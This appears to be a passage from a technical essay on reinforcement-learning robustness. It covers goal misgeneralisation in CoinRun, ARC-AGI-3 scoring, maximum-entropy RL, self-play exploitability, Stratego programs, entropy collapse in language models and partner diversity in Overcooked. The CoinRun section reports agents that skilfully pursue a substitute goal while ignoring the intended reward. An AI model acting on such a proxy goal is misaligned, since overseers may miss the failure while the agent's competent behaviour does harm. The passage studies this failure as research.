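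Wibowo and colleagues also compiled results from earlier benchmarks in which the policies could not learn after the change. In one, a PPO agent controlling a simulated running animal earned an average return of 5,751. Random noise in its observations reduced this to 901, but noise of the same nominal size in its actions reduced it only to 3,790. Noise of the same nominal size may not be equally disruptive in both cases, but the agent was clearly not robust to noise in general.

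Another benchmark used a simulated robot hand to test methods designed to withstand visual changes. A method called PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time in training conditions, 60% after large changes in colour and 16% after large changes in camera angle. Another method, SGQN, succeeded about 89% of the time in training conditions, 32% after the colour changes and 51% after the camera changes. Which method performed better therefore depended on the kind of change tested.

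### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong target

In all these cases, an agent might score badly because it has lost its skill or because it skilfully pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the second kind of failure with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin.

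During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then put it in random places without training the agent further. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The game generates new levels automatically, so the agent had to learn to handle many layouts, but the coin never moved. Going right therefore earned exactly the same reward in training as getting the coin, and the agent had no reason to prefer getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the resulting failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent earns little reward in new conditions because it acts competently as though it were pursuing a different reward from the one it trained on.

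They counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that reached the end without the coin. The first group had lost the skill to play the game, while the second still played well but pursued the wrong goal. More practice at dodging enemies would help only the first group.

The researchers also proposed a formal way to tell the two apart. It compares how well an agent's path fits each of two explanations: that the agent is heading for some goal, or that it follows an arbitrary rule linking situations to actions. In a test on a small grid, one policy reliably went to where the target had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so in CoinRun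 the researchers had to judge the goal from behaviour.

The agent might have learned to approach the tall wall at the end of each level, rather than to go right. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going and passed through. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The part that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

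The agent sometimes picks up the coin, which can make the failure look milder than it is. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on or near the route to the end, and an agent that survives longer will run into more of them. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have. The coin may have weakly attracted the agent, but the success rate alone is a misleading measure of how strongly.

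Placing coins randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for the coin much more often. This is what we would expect if ambiguity in training caused the problem, because a few informative examples should then reduce it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, found that it was enough to spread the coins over the last 20% of each level. Agents trained that way could find coins anywhere, so the network had been able to learn about coins all along.

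An agent can learn a substitute goal even if it doesn't match the real one perfectly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

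Developers can also leave a goal ambiguous without noticing. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to follow colour or shape, which its training did not specify.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its skill to reach very bad outcomes. Such an agent is also harder to spot, because someone watching the CoinRun agent clear every obstacle would have to check the score to see that anything was wrong.

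### Do language models escape the problem?

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues claim in a 2026 paper that when a large language model faces a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure". Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes the paper. A language model might be expected to cope better than an Atari agent, which learns only its own game, because it has been trained on text about thousands of games and can reason about a new one in words.

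They argue that designers build games around human intuition and common sense, so a person who has spent years handling objects understands much of a new game before touching the controls. They say a program driven by curiosity may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually get the hang of new mechanics in under ten hours. As a proper test, they propose having a program play the 100 most popular games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no earlier training on any of them and about as much playing time as a person would need.

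ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games played on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the abilities that the games should test. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unknown environments, reports that there are 25 public games, 55 that only the organisers use for testing and 55 reserved for a competition.

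When the foundation released the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them, and the best score by a leading language model was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

These percentages are not the share of games won. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, an agent's score on a level it completes depends on how many actions it took compared with a human baseline:

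level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

An agent that needs 40 actions on a level where the baseline is 20 scores 25% on that level. The score for a game is an average over its levels, with later levels weighted more. An agent could therefore score 0.5% by completing hardly any levels, or by completing all of them with about 14 times as many actions as the baseline. A score of 62.7% could come from completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from playing some games efficiently and failing at others.

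Scores also depend on the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game, stores what has happened so far and passes on the model's actions. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. The scores differ by 37 points with no change in the model, so they reflect the whole system and not just what the network has learned.

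*DiG-bench* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the early scores show an inability to learn rules. Its researchers rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 0.37% on the original benchmark in March. On the text versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five games, averaging 29 steps per level compared with 47 for people. The text versions could not reproduce all the spatial puzzles, and five games are a small sample, but much of the original difficulty may have come from seeing the grid rather than from working out what to do.

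Taken literally, the claim of "almost certain failure" no longer holds, because models now do well in at least one large set of games they have not seen, ARC-AGI-3. But Togelius and colleagues were mainly concerned with commercial video games, which are much longer and often demand quick reactions in a three-dimensional world. ARC-AGI-3 does not test those demands, and a good score on it is weak evidence of how a model would do in the 100 most popular games on Steam.

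A high score on ARC-AGI-3 also shows a different ability from the one the Atari agents lacked. An ARC-AGI-3 player expects a game it knows nothing about, can experiment, and keeps a record of what it finds, so it can adapt even with fixed weights. The *Pong* agent faced a game that looked exactly like the one it knew, so it had no obvious cue that its old habits would stop working. A system could be excellent at exploring unfamiliar games and still rely on habit in a familiar one.

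Chess offers some evidence that language models rely on similarity to their training data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that models played decently in positions like those they had probably seen in training, but much less well in unfamiliar ones, where they also made more illegal moves. The illegal moves are the stronger evidence. Although an unfamiliar position may be harder to play well, the rules for moving pieces are the same in every position, so a model that had learned them as general rules would follow them just as reliably in unfamiliar positions.

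The chess paper appeared in January 2026, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. It also changed only the positions, not the rules. A closer equivalent of the Atari experiments would change one rule in a game that a model plays well, such as limiting bishops to three squares per move, and count how often the model plays by the old rule. Researchers could tell the model about the change to test whether it can override a habit, or let it infer the change from rejected moves to test whether it detects that the habit no longer works.

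## Does a more random policy withstand change better?

A policy that mixes several ways of doing a task may still succeed when one of them stops working. The entropy bonus in Hanabi instead improved what the agents learned, without making their final play random. Choosing actions randomly after training can also protect a policy, but only against some changes, and it makes the policy perform worse in normal conditions.

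Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise

J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

where r is the reward, H is the policy's entropy and α is a weight that the designer chooses. With α = 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. The larger α is, the more reward the agent will give up in order to stay random. In a task with a single step, the best policy gives action i a probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/α). This is the formula from the Diplomacy agents with a uniform policy in place of the imitation of human players.

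### Randomness as insurance

The entropy term looks like a bonus for variety, but in a single-step task it is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who tampers with the rewards. Let p be the agent's probabilities and q any other distribution over the same actions. A standard result, Gibbs' inequality, says that −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ is never smaller than the entropy H(p), and that the two are equal when q = p. So

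α H(p) = min over q of −α Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Adding the expected reward to both sides gives

Σ pᵢ rᵢ + α H(p) = min over q of Σ pᵢ (rᵢ − α ln qᵢ)

The right-hand side is the agent's expected reward after an adversary replaces each reward rᵢ with rᵢ − α ln qᵢ. The qᵢ must add up to 1, which limits the changes the adversary can make. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy therefore maximises its worst expected reward across all the changes allowed.

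In this form the adversary can only add to the rewards, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. It does the most harm by adding least to the actions that the agent chooses most often. To let it lower rewards as well, we can give it a budget b, so that it may choose any new rewards r̃ᵢ that satisfy

Σ exp((rᵢ − r̃ᵢ)/α) ≤ exp(b)

The agent's guaranteed return is then Σ pᵢ rᵢ + α H(p) − αb. The budget reduces every policy's guarantee by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

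Suppose that an agent has two actions, worth 1.0 and 0.9, and that after training the first becomes worthless.

| Policy | Chance of choosing the first action | Return before the change | Return after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 55.0% | 0.955 | 0.405 |
| α = 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.999 | 0.006 |
| Deterministic | 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

The policy with α = 0.5 gives up 0.045 in normal conditions and keeps 0.405 after the change. The policy with α = 0.02 also comes from maximum-entropy training, but it has almost no protection against the change.

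The guaranteed return for α = 0.5 is 0.236, lower than 0.405. An adversary needs a budget of ln(exp(2) + 1), or about 2.13, to make the first action worthless while leaving the second alone. With that budget, it could do more damage by reducing the reward for both actions to 0.236. Against a deterministic policy, the same adversary would use its whole budget on the first action and push the return down to −0.063.

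Mixing makes sense here only because the designer doesn't know which action will fail. If the first action were known to fail 20% of the time, always taking the second would earn 0.9 on average, compared with 0.845 for the mixed policy and 0.8 for always taking the first. No mixture helps if both actions fail.

### Guarantees for longer tasks

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extended this argument to tasks with many steps. Their first theorem covers changes in the rewards. If rewards are finite and the policy gives every action some probability, the maximum-entropy objective equals the policy's worst return over a set of altered reward functions from which an adversary can choose. The adversary's changes are limited on average over the situations that the policy visits, so they can be large in a few situations or small in many.

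Their second theorem covers changes in the dynamics and asks for more. All rewards must be positive, and the randomness of the dynamics must have finite entropy. The agent also has to train on a different reward from the one the designer cares about:

pessimistic reward = (1/T) ln r + entropy of the next situation

where T is the number of steps. The logarithm makes very low rewards weigh heavily, which encourages caution. The second term favours places where the outcome is already random, because an adversary finds those harder to exploit. If J is the maximum-entropy objective for this pessimistic reward, then T × exp(J) is a lower bound on the policy's return under every altered version of the dynamics in the set. When the agent has a finite list of actions, the adversary's budget in this theorem is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so a more random policy has a guarantee that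 covers larger changes.

The theorem is hard to apply directly. A designer can ignore the second term of the pessimistic reward if the dynamics are equally random everywhere, but otherwise has to know or estimate how random they are. Eysenbach and Levine also note that their set of changes differs from those usually studied in robust control, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to those.

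The size of a change depends on the ratio of the old probability of each next situation to the new one. If a new wall makes a once-common move impossible, the new probability is zero and the ratio is infinite, so strictly speaking the theorem does not cover walls.

### Tests with obstacles and moved targets

Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), the best-known maximum-entropy algorithm, with TD3, a standard algorithm that learns a deterministic policy. The TD3 policy always pushed the puck along the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The SAC policy had learned many routes and often got past the obstacle.

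In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the SAC policy still succeeded, and beyond that both failed.

In one navigation task, adding random noise to a standard policy did not work as well as the randomness that SAC learned. The researchers put costly regions near the start and later added an L-shaped obstacle. The noise could get the standard policy around the obstacle, but it also drove it into the costly regions. The SAC policy had learned where it could act randomly without losing much reward, so it was nearly deterministic beside those regions and became more random once it was past them.

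Policies trained with different weights on entropy (α) all did well when the puck was left undisturbed, but when the researchers shifted it partway through an attempt, only the policy with the largest α coped with big shifts. This is the most convincing of the comparisons because the policies differ only in α, whereas SAC and TD3 also differ in other ways.

In a test with altered rewards, SAC did better than standard methods on the worst-case reward, which Eysenbach and Levine calculated as r − ln π(a | s). This result is less informative than it looks, because the average of −ln π(a | s) is the policy's entropy. The test therefore scored the agents on reward plus entropy, which SAC is trained to maximise.

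### Tasks that need precision

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) showed that the same preference for randomness can lead an agent away from the right action. In the paper's simplest example, an agent twice chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent earns 1 point if the second number is between −0.1 and 0.1 and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 point whatever the second number is.

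An agent that cares only about points should go to the good state and choose carefully. With continuous actions, the entropy of a uniform choice over a range of width w is ln w, which is negative for narrow ranges. With α = 1 and the example's slight discount ignored, the two states are worth

good state: 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61

bad state: −1 + ln 2 = −0.31

The agent therefore prefers the state where it is certain to lose, because it can take any action there. More training does not help, since this preference is the correct solution to the problem the designer set. SAC learned this mistake, while PPO chose the good state.

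The preference reverses if α is below about 0.87, so a designer could fix this example by lowering the weight. But Eysenbach and Levine found that only a large weight gave much protection. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the problem can arise in any task with continuous actions. Inserting extra states can make the maximum-entropy solution follow any policy, even the worst, without changing which policy earns the most reward.

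In one set of experiments, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC learned to fly the quadrotor with simplified flight dynamics but always failed with realistic ones. At one point in the driving task, the vehicle was about to leave the path, and only a narrow range of braking and steering could keep it on. SAC steered further off course because it was free to act randomly there.

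Randomness helped in other tasks. SAC beat PPO at controlling a hopping robot and a two-jointed arm, and at reaching a goal behind a wall. PPO got stuck on the near side of the wall, while SAC's randomness kept it exploring until it found the way round.

SAC and PPO differ in more than entropy, so comparing them does not by itself prove that entropy caused the failures. Better evidence comes from a modified SAC that ignored the entropy bonus wherever it distorted the value of actions too much. This version mostly corrected the vehicle's and the quadrotor's mistakes. All these tests used the training conditions, so they measure how much randomness hurts performance there, not whether it helps after conditions change.

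### Mixing in the right proportions

A player often needs some randomness against an opponent, but the probabilities have to suit the payoffs. In one version of matching pennies, two players each pick heads or tails. The row player gets 2 points if both pick heads, 1 if both pick tails and −1 if they differ, and the column player gets the opposite. If the row player picks heads with probability p, the average return is 3p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. At p = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 0, so uniform play guarantees an average of only 0. At p = 0.4, the row player is slightly less random and both returns are 0.2, so the guaranteed average rises to 0.2, which is the value of the game.

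The main reason to add an entropy bonus when training for such a game is to keep self-play from cycling. A bonus for both players damps the cycles, but it also moves the equilibrium towards uniform play.

| Weight on entropy (α) | Row player picks heads | Guaranteed return | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.9% | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 44.9% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 40.9% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 40% | 0.20 | 0 |

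A larger weight makes training more stable by protecting against cycles, but it moves the proportions further from the right ones. One solution is to start with a large weight and reduce it during training.

### Exploitability of regularised self-play

Adding a term that keeps a policy random, or close to a reference policy, is a form of regularisation. For years, many researchers assumed that only methods derived from game theory, not general-purpose algorithms such as PPO, would work in games with hidden information. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* by measuring exact exploitability.

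They used five large games, with about 6 to 27 million distinct situations a player can face, that were still small enough for exact calculation. One was liar's dice, a bluffing game. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players cannot see each other's moves. The researchers tested 50 combinations of settings for each of seven algorithms in each game, then retrained the best five with fresh random seeds. This came to 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

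Three of the algorithms were general-purpose: PPO, a variant of it called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. The last of these updates the policy by maximising

expected value − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, current policy)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy ρ, and if ρ is uniform, it works like an entropy bonus. The second keeps the policy from changing too much at once, and η sets the step size.

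The four methods designed for games did not outperform these three, and most were clearly worse. One of them, PSRO, trains a growing group of policies against one another. In each of the four board games, half of its settings gave an exploitability of at least 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible score. In a separate check with a trained attacker, magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of around 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of hidden Hex. At 0.20, a perfect attacker would win about 60% of games if none were drawn.

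These policies are still far from equilibrium. A classical algorithm that stores a separate entry for every situation reached exploitabilities of 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same two games. That approach is impractical for much larger games, so researchers use neural networks despite their higher exploitability.

The weight on entropy strongly affected the results. The tests included weights up to 0.4, but the best average results came from weights between 0.05 and 0.2, so more entropy was not always better. Popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01, and earlier researchers who kept them may have blamed PPO for poor results caused by this setting.

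Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games resemble one another, that they tested only one version of each rival method, and that preliminary runs suggested every algorithm would keep improving with longer training. One of the weaker methods, R-NaD, also relies on regularisation, so regularisation alone does not ensure a good result.

Hidden information does not always require randomness. In the ordinary version of one of the Hex games, a player who tries to move onto an occupied cell chooses again. On a 3×3 board, the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. This strategy has zero entropy and zero exploitability. In the "abrupt" version, the player loses the turn instead. The winning strategy no longer works, and the first player's advantage under perfect play falls from 1 to 0.38.

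### Stratego from DeepNash to Ataraxos

Stratego is a much larger test of regularised self-play. Each player arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights, so a player whose habits reveal the ranks will lose to a careful opponent.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned Stratego from scratch with R-NaD. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes the training as a cycle of three steps. The first step modifies the game to discourage the policy from moving far from a reference policy. The second finds a solution to the modified game, and the third makes that solution the new reference policy.

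DeepMind (2022) said DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this record overstated its strength. DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games that counted, but most strong players had left the site by then. Its opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

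Sokota and colleagues have a stake in the comparison because they built a rival program, Ataraxos, but the championship results support them. When they asked for a direct match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, the match took place in July 2025 and *Nature* published the work in its 1 October 2026 issue. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra $100 for each win. In later demonstration games at the world championship, Ataraxos won 38 and lost 2.

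Sokota and colleagues began training with strong regularisation and large policy updates, then reduced both over time. The program did not reach its full strength if they reduced the regularisation too slowly. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its entropy collapsed, it stopped learning well and it often became easy to exploit. The finished program is much less random than it was early in training, though it still varies its setups and moves.

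Ataraxos searches before each move by guessing the hidden pieces, playing out possible continuations and adjusting its policy slightly. A penalty keeps the adjusted policy close to the trained one. Without this penalty, the program's Elo rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it achieved with no search, because the search was finding moves that worked against its own policy but failed against other opponents. Removing the pull towards random moves lowered the rating by only 44 points, which is within the margin of error. In this part of the system, staying close to a well-trained policy mattered far more than staying random.

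The match is strong evidence that Ataraxos plays better than any human, but it does not measure how the program would do against a best response, the strategy that exploits it most. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 a game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. A best response would earn at least that much, but we already know it would earn at least 0 against any policy if the players take turns moving first. The program's exploitability could therefore be close to zero or very large.

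Niemeijer's freedom to adapt makes the match a better test than a series of games against unsuspecting strangers. Still, 20 games are few compared with the millions that an automated attacker can play, and KataGo had years of strong results before anyone found the ring. Ataraxos may be safer because its training was designed for a game in which predictable players lose. The training code is public, so other researchers could test this.

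### Entropy collapse in language models

Language models can have trouble with falling entropy similar to Ataraxos's. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, the words or pieces of words it writes one at a time. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. The training makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely, which leaves less probability for everything else. The model then tries fewer alternatives and is less likely to find better ones. When entropy falls rapidly in this way, researchers call it entropy collapse.

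*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and that the agent stopped exploring. If every choice were between two tokens, and the figures are in nats, the less likely token's probability would have fallen from about 4.7% to 1.3%.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traced the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, meaning choices that turned out better than the model's average. Changing the weight of these tokens in training gave some control over entropy. Other common remedies, also used in games, are an entropy bonus and a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that several such methods slowed the collapse, but warns that a fixed entropy bonus is very sensitive to its setting. A bonus that switches on only when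 entropy falls below a target is more flexible, but requires choosing the target. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) adds that these remedies can make training unstable or limit how much reward the model can gain.

Entropy collapse probably holds back training. According to theoretical work summarised in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), less varied answers give the model less to learn from, and its final performance suffers. It is much less clear whether collapse also makes a model worse at unfamiliar problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says that models whose answers have lost diversity struggle with even slight variations of a problem, but it takes this claim from earlier work and does not test it.

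*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* comes closer to addressing this question. Entropy fell faster on prompts like those used in training than on other prompts, so the model became most predictable on familiar prompts. Models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Poor calibration would make failures on new problems harder to notice, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

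A model that has mastered a type of problem should be confident about it, so low entropy alone is not a fault. Long training on a narrow set of problems could also lower entropy and weaken performance elsewhere without the lower entropy causing the weaker performance. To test whether low entropy itself weakens performance, researchers would have to take models that do equally well on the training problems but differ in entropy, and compare them on changed problems.

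## Does training on more varied players and environments help?

Varied training can teach a policy responses it would otherwise never need, whereas randomness spreads its choices over actions it has already learned to use. Varied training usually helps when the variety resembles the changes the agent later meets. It is less clear that more variety is always better, since two 2026 studies tested this in the same cooking game and reached opposite conclusions.

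### Keeping old opponents

Self-play can go round in circles because each version of the agent only has to beat the latest one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues proposed alongside their Laser Tag experiments, avoids this by keeping every policy trained so far. In a two-player game it works as follows:

1. Give each player a set containing one policy, often a random one.
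2. Play every policy in one set against every policy in the other, and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is a whole policy, and calculate how often each player should use each policy.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against an opponent who draws a policy from that mixture before every game.
5. Add the new policies to the sets and return to step 2, until a new policy no longer gains anything.

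In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both sets start with "always rock". The best response is paper. In the smaller game with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next response is scissors. Self-play would then go back to rock, but here the sets contain all three moves, so the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third, no response can earn more than zero, and the process stops.

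If the rule in step 3 puts all the weight on the newest policy, the cycle returns. Giving every policy equal weight produces fictitious play, an older method that can be slow. For example, against an even mixture of rock and paper, paper earns an average of 0.5 a round and scissors earns 0, so the method adds more copies of paper before it adds scissors.

Lanctot and colleagues found that agents trained with a version of PSRO lost much less of their score when they played Laser Tag with agents they had not trained with. But every new policy takes a full training run, and the table of results between policies grows quickly. In a symmetrical game, 100 policies have 4,950 different pairings. The computation required may partly explain PSRO's poor results in Rudolph and colleagues' hidden-information board games, where it had to divide each run of 10 million steps among many policies.

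### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which each side builds and fights with an army from one of three races. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). All the agents began by imitating human games, then trained together in a "league" that also kept frozen copies of earlier versions.

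| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Returns to its imitation weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Itself (35% of games), past versions of every agent (50%), past exploiters and old versions it has started losing to (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents, current or past | Each time the league saves a copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | Past versions of every agent | Sometimes |

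Main agents met difficult opponents more often than easy ones. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, the weight for choosing that opponent can be (1 − x)². Suppose a main agent beats three past opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays 71% of these games against the opponent it beats least often and 1% against the one it beats most often.

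The exploiters help find weaknesses that training against old opponents alone may never reveal. An agent that has to do well against everybody has little reason to perfect a trick that works on only one opponent, whereas a main exploiter only has to beat the main agents. When it finds a weakness, a frozen copy of it joins the league and the main agents train against that copy. The exploiter then goes back to its imitation weights, which encourages it to look for a different weakness instead of refining the same attack.

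AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players with all three races. Each of its 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's AI processors for 44 days, or almost 17,000 processor-days in total, and nine of the 12 served only as training opponents. The ranking measures success against people, so it does not show how AlphaStar would do against an attacker trained against its frozen final version. KataGo remained vulnerable to attack after nine rounds of attack and defence, a simpler method related to AlphaStar's league but with one attacker at a time.

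### Partners from many training runs

In a cooperative game, the equivalent of a league is a pool of partners. Researchers train the pool, freeze it, and then train a new agent, often called the cooperator, to earn the highest average score with partners drawn from the pool.

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), from Strouse, McKee and colleagues' *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), builds the pool from ordinary self-play. The researchers train several agents that differ only in random seed and save three copies of each: one before training, one when it reaches half its final score, and one at the end. The different seeds are meant to produce agents with different conventions, and the early copies provide less skilled partners.

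Different seeds can still settle on the same convention. Maximum-entropy population training (MEP) tries to prevent this by training all the partners at once and rewarding them for a high population entropy. If π̄ is the average of the N partners' policies, the population entropy in situation s is

H(π̄(· | s)), where π̄(a | s) = (1/N) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

Three rock-paper-scissors players who each always play a different move have a population entropy of ln 3, but so do three identical players who choose at random. A high value can therefore come from players who each act randomly as well as from a varied group. MEP also trains the cooperator more often with the partners it does worst with.

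Hidden-utility self-play (HSP) gives partners different preferences by assigning each one random rewards for events such as picking up an onion or serving a dish, so one may learn to fetch ingredients and another to serve. CoMeDi, introduced in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, adds partners that score badly when paired with those already in the pool, on the theory that they must be following a different convention.

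### Several solutions in one agent

A single network can also learn several ways to do the same task. In *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020), Kumar, Kumar and colleagues gave a policy an extra input z, a label that stays fixed for a whole attempt and selects a style of behaviour. Their method, structured maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, uses a training reward of roughly this form:

r + α · [1 if the attempt's return is within ε of the best, otherwise 0] · ln(q(z | s)/p(z))

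Here p(z) is the probability of drawing label z, and q(z | s) is a second network's estimate of the probability that z is the current label, given the situation s. With five equally likely labels, the logarithm is ln 5 = 1.61 if the network is certain of the right label and zero if it gives all five the same probability. The policy gets a bonus for styles that are easy to tell apart, but only if they also do the task well. This method rewards recognisably different solutions, whereas ordinary maximum-entropy training can spread probability over small variations of one solution.

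Kumar and colleagues tested simulated walking robots with new obstacles, pushes and failing motors. The agent tried each of the styles it had learned for a few episodes, then kept the one that worked best. Its weights did not change, but it needed those trial runs, so the method would help less in a task where the agent cannot try again after failing.

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues similarly trained a team of AlphaZero chess players within one network. They rewarded the players for using their pieces in different ways and added a rule for choosing between their suggestions. The team solved twice as many of the hardest test puzzles as a single AlphaZero. These included positions associated with the physicist Roger Penrose, which people can see are drawn but chess programs tend to misjudge. The players also specialised in different openings. Picking the right player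 for each opening made the team 50 Elo points stronger than the single AlphaZero, equivalent to scoring about 57% against it. The team benefited from its variety because it had a way to choose the right player, which an agent cooperating with a stranger may not have.

### How to measure diversity

All of these methods aim for diversity, but they measure it differently. One option is to compare actions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, placed the partners from a pool in the same situations and calculated

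diversity = H(average policy) − average of the partners' own entropies

averaged over situations. Subtracting the individual entropies corrects the problem with population entropy. The three specialists at rock-paper-scissors still score ln 3, but the three identical random players score zero. The table gives the results for pools of eight partners in the five standard kitchens of *Overcooked*, the cooking game in which Carroll and colleagues tested agents with people.

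| Partner pool | Average diversity | Diversity of the two most similar partners in any kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 0.429 | 0.079 |
| MEP | 0.336 | 0.005 |
| FCP | 0.309 | 0.067 |
| Self-play agents trained in many kitchens | 0.299 | 0.089 |

The average can hide near-duplicates, such as two of MEP's eight partners that behaved almost identically in one kitchen. It also cannot be used to rank training methods. The many-kitchen pool in the last row had the lowest average, but the cooperator trained with it later did best with people. That cooperator had other advantages, so the result is not evidence against diversity.

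A second approach compares whole trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions in an episode. Two cooks who fetch onions by different routes have different trajectories, but a partner would respond to both the same way, by handling the plates and serving.

A measure based on responses avoids this. Ni and colleagues define the similarity of two pairs of agents, A and B, as

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

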